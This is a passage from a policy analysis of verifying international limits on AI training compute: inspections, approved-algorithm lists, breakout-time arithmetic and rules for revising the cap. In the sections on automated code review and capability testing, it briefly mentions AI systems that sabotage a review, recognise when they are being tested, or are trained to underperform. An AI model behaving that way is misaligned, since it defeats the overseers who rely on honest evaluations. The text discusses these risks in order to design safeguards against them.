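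The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, and the state cannot refuse. A similar right would help detect covert AI research because researchers usually write down their ideas and results. But someone would have to know which building to inspect, and no member has used the convention's right in nearly three decades. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country could approve searches, so that local officials don't block them or tip off the target.

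*Article IX* of the draft treaty uses several of these mechanisms. Each country would set up an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what the treaty forbids, and punishes violations. The treaty's international inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work and live, and place auditors in organisations whose permitted work closely resembles restricted research. Each national agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. This would give a researcher who stumbled on a better training method a legal way to declare it, and so one less reason to keep quiet. The treaty requires these reports to be passed on, but they would go first to an agency controlled by the researcher's own government, which might want to keep the method for itself.

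Tracking people in this way could easily become a tool of political repression, and Scher warns against adopting it without safeguards. It would also become less useful as AI systems replace human researchers, because there would be fewer people who might confide in colleagues or seek asylum for their families. Inspectors would then have to rely on searching for chips again.

Hardware monitoring cannot fill that gap by itself. Baker and colleagues describe six independent layers of verification, designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three layers use people, and three use features of chips or devices attached to them. Devices attached to declared chips provide no information about undeclared ones, and a search for large clusters can miss a research team with eight chips.

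### Checking declared work for new methods

Inspectors could require a declared company to let an AI system screen all its code, experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only findings relevant to the agreement, such as code for a new training algorithm, so the inspectors would not see the company's other secrets. It could review far more material than human auditors can. But the inspectors would have to make sure that the company submits everything and that nobody can trick the system. The system might also miss things or sabotage the review.

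Companies could also register research plans in advance. That would prevent accidental violations, and a company that skipped registration could hardly claim ignorance later. Registration would help less with unexpected results, because no one can reliably predict what research will lead to.

The access that gives inspectors assurance also gives them opportunities to spy, which is an old problem in arms control. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. The problem is worse for AI methods, because an inspector has to see a method to check whether it is new, and can remember it afterward. An automated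 reviewer that reveals only its verdict might ease this problem if both sides trust it.

In Gan's example, the period in which both countries gain from a pause lasts 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

#### The approved-algorithm list

The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies a "whitelist" of approved methods to training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Monitored runs could use any algorithm that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would treat a newer one as evidence of illegal research.

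The list is useful because a covert team can find a method on a small hidden cluster but would like to do the full training run on one of the largest clusters, which are likely to be declared. Inspectors who read the code of every monitored run could catch the new method then, which is why Scher counts this review among the most valuable mechanisms. The review would not stop a team with enough hidden chips for the full run.

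The list also creates a problem with methods that laboratories kept secret before the agreement was signed. These methods are legal, but inspectors who have never seen them can't tell them from new ones. A laboratory could reveal such a method or leave it out of monitored runs. A dishonest laboratory could claim that a new discovery was an old secret. One of Scher's suggestions is a cryptographically signed record of a company's code for later audit. This might settle such disputes if companies had to create the record on the day the agreement was signed, because it would show which methods they already had without publishing them.

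Better data would be harder to detect than a better algorithm. Inspectors would need proof that a company had trained a model on the data it declared. Researchers have proposed ways to get such proof, but none is ready for use. The parties would then have to agree on what counts as a prohibited improvement. Scher suggests limits on AI-generated text or on the subjects the data covers, both crude substitutes for measuring quality.

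#### Tests for unexplained capability gains

If training compute and research are both frozen, models should stop improving. Inspectors could test new models and investigate any that perform better than their declared compute explains. This might reveal a method kept secret since before the agreement was signed, or an undeclared discovery, but only if the owner used it in a model that inspectors can test. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

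Ordinary differences in efficiency between models also make violations harder to detect. Mertens and colleagues estimated how efficiently each model turned training compute into a score on MMLU-Pro, after accounting for its developer and release date. Among ten major developers, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If these differences roughly follow a bell curve on a log scale, about one model in 18 would be at least ten times as efficient as its developer's norm without any violation. On a hard mathematics test, the ratio was 186, and the same assumption gives about one model in eight.

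A hidden tenfold gain could thus pass as normal variation, and a threshold strict enough to catch it would raise many false alarms. A hundredfold gain would stand out on MMLU-Pro, where only about one ordinary model in 1,400 would differ from the norm by that much. Inspectors might do better than these figures suggest, because some of the variation comes from models that specialise in particular subjects. Exact compute records and secret tests would probably narrow the normal range, though nobody has measured by how much.

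### The effect on a breakout estimate

Suppose the prohibited capability takes 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP with the best methods inspectors know of, and a party has hidden 1,000 H100s. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, the inspectors calculate that a training run would last 300 days. They expect to notice the project after 120 days, which would leave 180 days to respond. But the party has a secret method that cuts the compute by a factor of ten, so the run takes 30 days and the party has the capability three months before anyone notices.

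| Hidden gain | Length of the run | When the run ends, compared with detection on day 120 | Chips needed to finish in 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 days | 180 days after | 1,000 |
| 2× | 150 days | 30 days after | 500 |
| 3× | 100 days | 20 days before | 333 |
| 10× | 30 days | 90 days before | 100 |

If the hidden gain is a factor *k*, the true breakout time is

*T*₀ / *k* + *P*,

where *T*₀ is the inspectors' estimate for the run and *P* is the time for all other work. The inspectors overestimate the length of the run by exactly the factor that they don't know about. Their error for the whole project is smaller, because *P* stays the same. With a *P* of 60 days, the true breakout time is 90 days instead of 360, so they are wrong by a factor of four.

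A hidden gain removes the whole response time if it is at least *T*₀ / (*D* − *P*), where *D* is the detection time and is longer than *P*. In this example, that threshold is 2.5× if *P* is zero and 5× if *P* is 60 days. One secret invention as good as the transformer, which gave an estimated 7.2× gain, would be enough in either case.

Detection may also take longer than the inspectors expect. A shorter run gives informants less time to come forward. If each of 100 people has a 1% chance per year of informing, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one does so during the run falls from 56% over 300 days to 8% over 30. The party could instead keep the 300-day schedule and hide only 100 chips, while intelligence services looked for a cluster of 1,000.

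The same error applies to small legal clusters. MIRI thinks other parties might notice if 16 H100s were used for a 10^24 FLOP training run, because it would take two years, which is unusually long. With a secret 10× efficiency gain, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 73 days, a normal length for a training run.

If a project is still waiting for better methods, a hidden gain instead brings the start of its run forward by log₂ *k* halving times, or about 25 months for a factor of ten if efficiency improves 3× a year. If the remaining run would still be longer than τ, the project keeps waiting and later trains for as long as it would have without the gain. Inspectors then have as much time to catch the run as they expected, but in this example it starts about two years earlier. A secret method matters much less for an open breakout in a large declared facility. A facility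 with 100,000 H100s could do the original run in three days, so *P* already makes up nearly all of the breakout time.

A tenfold error is plausible. If efficiency was improving 10× a year before the agreement, a laboratory with a seven-month lead would start with a hidden gain of 3.8×. Covert research at 2.1× a year, the illustrative pace for a tenth of the former effort, would bring the total to 10× after about 16 months. If inspectors assumed that the ban had stopped all progress, their error would grow every year. They could reduce it by including an expected rate of covert progress in their estimate, but that would not account for a sudden discovery. Any hidden gain makes the true breakout time shorter than the estimate, so the parties have to allow a margin for it when they set the cap.

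## Setting a cap with a margin and revising it

A training cap's margin is the compute needed for the prohibited capability divided by the compute the cap allows. Efficiency gains shrink this margin. The MIRI draft sets its prohibition threshold at 100 times its monitoring threshold, so the 100-fold column below also shows when a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP at signing would fit into unmonitored runs.

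| Efficiency gain per year | 10-fold gap closes after | 100-fold gap closes after | 1,000-fold gap closes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

For a 100-fold gap, the slowest and fastest rates of algorithmic efficiency gain give dates more than five years apart, so an analyst has to say how likely each rate is.

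### The chance that the gap has closed

Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10× a year, with 80% odds that the rate lies between 2× and 50×. Ten is five times the lower end and a fifth of the upper end, so a lognormal distribution fits, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. For a yearly rate *g*, ln *g* has a mean of ln 10 = 2.30 and a standard deviation of ln 5 / 1.28 = 1.26. A 100-fold gap closes within *t* years if *g*^*t* is at least 100, which means that ln *g* is at least 4.61/*t*. The probability of this is

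1 − Φ((4.61/*t* − 2.30) / 1.26),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

The first column below uses this formula. The second uses the faster and wider estimate from Scher's post for MIRI. The third uses Ho's rate but also treats the target as uncertain, with an 80% chance that the gap at signing is between 10-fold and 1,000-fold.

| Years after signing | 10× a year (2× to 50×) | 20× a year (2× to 200×) | 10× a year, target also uncertain |
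|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 19% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 79% | 71% |
| 4 | 82% | 85% | 81% |

All these figures assume that the agreement does not slow research and that a single unknown rate holds throughout. If the rate varied independently from year to year, fast and slow years would partly cancel out, and the 82% after four years would rise to 97%.

The median time for the gap to close is about two years in both the first and last columns, but the chance of failure in the first year is about five times as high in the last column. A median breakout time can also hide the risk of a much shorter one. If efficiency improves at the median rate of 10× a year, then two years after signing, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach a target that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP at signing in 3.8 months. There is also a one-in-ten chance that the rate is above 50× a year, in which case they would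 need less than five days.

The early dates deserve more weight because it is much harder to recover from a cap that is too high than from one that is too low. Governments can raise a low cap at their next meeting, but *The Closing Window* rates both continued algorithmic progress and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. The parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

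### How large the margin has to be

A cap has to hold until a revised one takes effect. If that takes *T* years and the parties accept a probability *p* of failure, they should set

cap = *C* / *g*ₚ^*T*,

where *C* is the compute the capability takes at signing and *g*ₚ is the yearly rate that has only a probability *p* of being exceeded. With Ho's distribution, a 10% chance of failure means planning for 50× a year. The margin is then 50 for a cap that has to last one year and 2,500 for one that has to last two. For a 5% chance of failure, the margins are about 79 and 6,200.

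For a target of 10^26 FLOP, a two-year cap with a 10% chance of failure would be 4 × 10^22 FLOP, while planning for the median rate of efficiency gains would give 10^24. If the cap is revised every year instead of every two years, the first cap can be 50 times higher, at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, with the same 10% risk in that year. Lawful developers would therefore benefit greatly from a reliable revision process.

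By this standard, the prohibition threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft lasts a fairly short time. Its margin is a factor of 500 against a target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be used up in 2.7 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year and in 19 months if it improves 50× a year. MIRI expected one to two years to pass before entry into force. At 10× a year, that delay alone would cut the margin to between 5 and 50.

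*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with regulatory thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The rules above those thresholds differ, but the range equals four years of algorithmic progress at 10× a year. A proposal that gives a threshold without a date and an assumed rate of progress is therefore incomplete.

### What each design choice delays

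The next table shows the effect of changing one feature of an agreement at a time. The starting case has a target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a training cap of 10^24, 1,000 hidden H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, and efficiency improving 10× a year. It leaves out *P*, the time for work other than training.

| Change | Target fits under the training cap after | Hidden cluster finishes after |
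|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Training cap ten times lower | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Training cap that falls 10× a year | Never, while inspectors can enforce it | 2.3 years |
| A tenth as many hidden chips | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |
| A tenth of the former research effort | 8.5 years | 5.7 years |

The last row assumes that the pace of research follows the square root of effort, the more pessimistic of the two assumptions used earlier.

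A lower training cap stops declared facilities from producing stronger models that a violator could steal or distil. Without it, inspectors would have no grounds to object when a declared facility trains something dangerous with less compute. It does not constrain the hidden cluster, because the cluster's owner is ignoring the cap anyway.

#### A low cap from the start

The MIRI draft relies mainly on setting its thresholds low at the start. This involves two gambles, that existing methods are not dangerous below 10^24 FLOP and that illicit research will not make runs below 10^22 FLOP dangerous. The first gamble fails if existing methods are more capable than the draft assumes. New methods should not affect it if inspectors do their job, because they approve the methods used in runs between the two thresholds. The second gamble becomes riskier over time. If a capability takes slightly more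 than 10^24 FLOP at signing, a 100-fold efficiency gain brings it within reach of unmonitored runs. Without a slowdown in research, there is an even chance of such a gain within two years.

Starting with a low cap would immediately stop many companies and some universities from training models that appear harmless, since the drafters estimate that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. MIRI grants that too low a threshold would waste "a huge amount of value". It set the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, which limits how low the draft could start.

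#### A cap that falls on a schedule

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a falling ceiling on training compute in 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, to compensate for more efficient training. The simplest version falls at the same rate as the compute requirement:

cap(*t*) = cap₀ × e^(−*t*/τ),

where cap₀ is the cap at signing and τ is *h* / ln 2, as before. If the schedule matches the real rate, the margin stays constant. If it assumes 3× a year and the real rate is 10×, the margin still shrinks 3.3-fold each year.

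If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year and the cap is lowered to match, a cap of 10^24 FLOP falls to 10^22 in two years. One H100 at 50% utilisation performs about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a single chip could then break the rule by running for eight months. A consumer graphics card a sixth as fast would perform 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. The cap reaches that level after 31 months, or after 5.4 years if efficiency improves 3× a year. After that, inspectors would have to monitor gaming computers. *The Closing Window* describes compute-based governance as probably infeasible once a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

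Chip caps reach this limit sooner. A cap of 16 H100s that falls 10× a year would drop below one H100 after 14 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of monitored compute has to grow over time or be large from the beginning. A falling cap therefore works for a few years at most, and for less time if efficiency improves quickly, which is when the parties need it most.

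#### Fewer chips, or less research

Inspectors can reduce the number of hidden chips only by finding them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked which kinds of enforcement stop working as the compute needed for a violation falls. They expect controls on declared chips and new production to keep working, although at a higher cost as more actors become able to cheat. The search for hidden chips fails first. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

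Sales records are not yet good enough to fill the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Most of the remaining 4.5 million belong to China or to smaller companies, but the owners of hundreds of thousands or millions of chips are unknown. A cluster of 1,000 chips would be a tiny part of that remainder. Intelligence services would do better than a research group using public sources, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that small sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

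A research ban is the only change in the table that improves both columns. If a ban cut research effort to a tenth of its former level, and the pace of algorithmic progress followed the square root of effort, the chance that a 100-fold gap closes within four years would fall from 82% to 14%. That estimate depends on a guess about how many people would obey the ban, so setting a high cap in the expectation that the ban will work would be risky.

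### Who revises the cap, and how quickly

The EU's AI Act already requires the European Commission to amend its compute thresholds when necessary in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", according to JD Supra's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as a model for an international agreement, because the Commission can act without a full vote of the European Parliament. However, the Commission works within one legal system, whereas rival governments would have to agree to any revision of a treaty.

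*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft treaty, sets an initial prohibition at 10^24 FLOP and has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Miotti expects the threshold to fall as methods improve but gives no formula. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this yearly review with Heim and Koessler's suggestion that revisions could come as often as every couple of months.

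The interval matters because a cap becomes too high by a factor of *g*^*L*, where *L* is the number of years between an efficiency gain and the revision that responds to it. If efficiency improves 10× a year (*g* = 10), the cap is 1.5 times too high after a lag of two months, 10 times after a year, and 32 times after 18 months. If an annual conference revises the cap using six-month-old measurements, the lag could reach 18 months just before the next meeting.

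The MIRI draft has a faster procedure, which lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China, the council's first members, each have a veto. Thirty days of ordinary progress at 10× a year lowers the requirement by only 17%, so the emergency power is mainly useful after a sudden discovery. The veto is the weak point when progress is steady, because either country could keep an outdated cap in place by doing nothing. If the parties agreed on a schedule at signing, the cap would fall automatically, and a party that objected would need the other's consent to stop it.

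#### What inspectors could measure

Revising the cap also requires evidence. Inspectors would have two advantages over the researchers who produced the published estimates: they would know the exact compute of declared runs, and they could keep their tests secret. But they would have fewer new models to study.

Scher and colleagues want the technical body to test models trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so that it can track any progress made despite the ban and adjust the thresholds. But developers may use only approved methods in those runs, so the tests are likely to catch only careless violators.

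Inspectors could instead run their own reference experiments. Whenever a new method became public or turned up in an inspection, a supervised laboratory would train a few models of several sizes with and without it, and estimate the compute-equivalent gain. For small models, this would measure the quantity the cap depends on within weeks. It would not reveal methods that stay secret, and estimates from small experiments could be badly wrong when the gain depends on scale. The laboratory would also hold one of the world's best collections of restricted methods, which would make it a target for spies.

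### Limits based on a target breakout time

An online proposal from September 2026 suggests setting limits as the Iran deal did, by first choosing a breakout time. It recommends at least two to three years, so that the true figure is likely to be at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. The prohibited capabilities would be fully autonomous AI self-improvement and the ability to carry out biological attacks. Governments could allow stronger models if they allowed fewer chips, or the reverse. If someone leaked a more efficient method, the authority would consider withdrawing the strongest permitted model and destroying its parameters. If someone released a model above the permitted level, the authority would lower the chip cap.

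Breakout time is the right quantity to aim for because it can be compared directly with the time other states need to respond. Nobody can measure it, so it has to be calculated from an assumed target, rate and number of hidden chips. The next table shows the largest hidden cluster compatible with a given breakout time at signing, found by solving the waiting formula for a target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, again without *P*.

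| Target breakout time | 3× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31,500 H100s | 19,800 H100s | 6,700 H100s |
| 2 years | 10,500 H100s | 1,980 H100s | 135 H100s |
| 3 years | 3,500 H100s | 198 H100s | 3 H100s |

At the median rate, a three-year breakout time requires confidence that no party has hidden more than about 200 H100s, far fewer than satellites can reliably find. Promising three years with only a 10% chance of being wrong about the rate would require finding nearly every chip.

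The proposal's allowance for error is more realistic. With 198 hidden H100s, the breakout time at signing is three years if algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year and 23 months if it grows 50×, both above the one-year minimum. A year later, with the same limits and no slowdown in research, those times fall to 24 and 11 months. At the faster rate, the allowance therefore lasts about a year before someone has to tighten the limits. Lowering the legal limit on chips wouldn't reduce the number of hidden ones, so tightening would mean better detection, slower research or weaker permitted models.

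The response to leaks has other problems. The proposal uses a 20% efficiency gain as a simple example, but that equals less than a month of progress at 10× a year and hardly justifies destroying a model. A leak as large as the transformer's estimated 7.2× gain would equal ten months of progress. To distinguish small gains from large ones, the authority would have to test the leaked method, probably in more than one size of model. It could not test a method that a covert team had kept secret. Even after a public leak, ordering a model destroyed achieves little if other states can't verify that every copy is gone.

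### Limits that follow measured capability

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes an American law under which compute rules would be adjusted in response to tests of AI models. The rules would govern how companies divide their compute instead of capping a training run. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code it publishes, with limited exceptions. The government would measure the capability of the best models, including unreleased ones, and change the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow.

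The measurements would use a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private benchmarks that companies can't train for. Government or independent auditors would have extensive access to the companies. The AI Futures Project expects that some companies might train their models to underperform deliberately. It suggests fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and using AI auditors to review the companies' research for signs of such training.

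Revising the cap could work reasonably well where companies keep training new models, because each model provides a new measurement. Even then, the rules change only after a more capable model exists. A month's delay may be acceptable if the aim is to slow progress, but not if it is to prevent a particular model from ever existing.

Capability scores are a poor guide to breakout time during a halt. In Gan's model of a pause, the visible gap between the two countries stays the same even as the catch-up time falls. Better methods would be just as hard to see, because scores would stay flat in every inspected facility while the compute needed to reach them fell. Capability divided by compute would be more informative than capability alone, but inspectors could measure it only on new models trained with the new methods.

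International auditing would also take longer to arrange. The AI Futures Project notes that the United States and China would have more trouble agreeing on auditors than one government would, and that an international slowdown has to deal with chips outside the agreement. Auditors inside known companies can't measure what those chips produce.

### Objections to low and falling caps

The cap mostly burdens lawful users. The MIRI draft reduces that burden by leaving existing models in use and allowing exceptions, some of them above the prohibition threshold. How much a falling cap restricts lawful developers depends on whether they can use new methods. If research stays open, better methods make up for the lower cap, and developers can keep training models as capable as before. Under a research ban, they are limited to old methods, so each reduction weakens the best model they can train. A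 reduction meant to counter secret progress would then mainly penalise those who obey the ban.

States may also refuse limits that keep falling. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments will probably change their assessment of AI faster than in other areas of policy, and will prefer agreements they can get out of. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty, though many let a member withdraw. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10× a year, the compute requirement would halve during the notice period.

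Scher and colleagues answer part of this objection with precedents. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set limits that forced its members to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. These cases show that great powers will sometimes accept limits below what they already have. They are weaker evidence that a state would accept a cap that drops tenfold every year, because ships and warheads did not become ten times easier to build each year.

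Nobody knows how much compute the dangerous capability requires. The hardest objection to answer is that this makes any particular cap arbitrary, since the same uncertainty would justify a cap of 10^20 FLOP or a ban on all training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake. MIRI starts from the largest models of late 2025, which it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, and sets the cap well below their training compute.

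That gives the cap a defensible starting point, but it becomes outdated. Existing models show that a certain amount of compute was safe with the methods of their time, and each efficiency gain makes the same compute more powerful. The parties could deal with the unknown target as they deal with the unknown rate, by choosing a range and a chance of failure they can accept. The numbers would still be judgements, but other governments could see them and argue about them.

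### A checklist for judging an estimate

Someone who receives an estimate of breakout time, or a proposed cap based on one, can check it against these questions:

1. **What capability does it concern, and how much compute does that take?** The compute figure is an assumption, so the conclusion should survive making it ten times smaller.
2. **On what date does the compute figure apply?** A figure from two years before signing may be 9 times too high at 3× a year, or 100 times too high at 10×.
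3. **Does the rate fit the violator?** Rebuilding a known model with a teacher available calls for a different rate from passing the frontier. Check that the estimate counts distillation and reasoning training only once.
4. **What happens at the fast end?** An estimate that gives only a median should be recalculated at 50× a year.
5. **How much does the agreement slow research?** A long breakout time may depend entirely on a guess about obedience to a ban. Look for the result without any slowdown.
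6. **Which chips does the violator have?** The number of chips, arithmetic precision and utilisation should all be stated, and the number should be at least as large as a cluster that inspectors could miss.
7. **When does the party decide to cheat?** A figure for the day of signing is too long for an agreement that is three years old.
8. **How much time is left for everything except training?** In an old agreement or an open breakout, this can be nearly the whole answer.
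9. **Is there an allowance for secret methods?** Divide the length of the training run by 3 and by 10, and see whether it still ends after the expected detection time.
10. **Who can lower the cap, on what evidence, and how fast?** Add the delay in measurement to the delay in decision, and check that the margin covers the efficiency gains made in that time.
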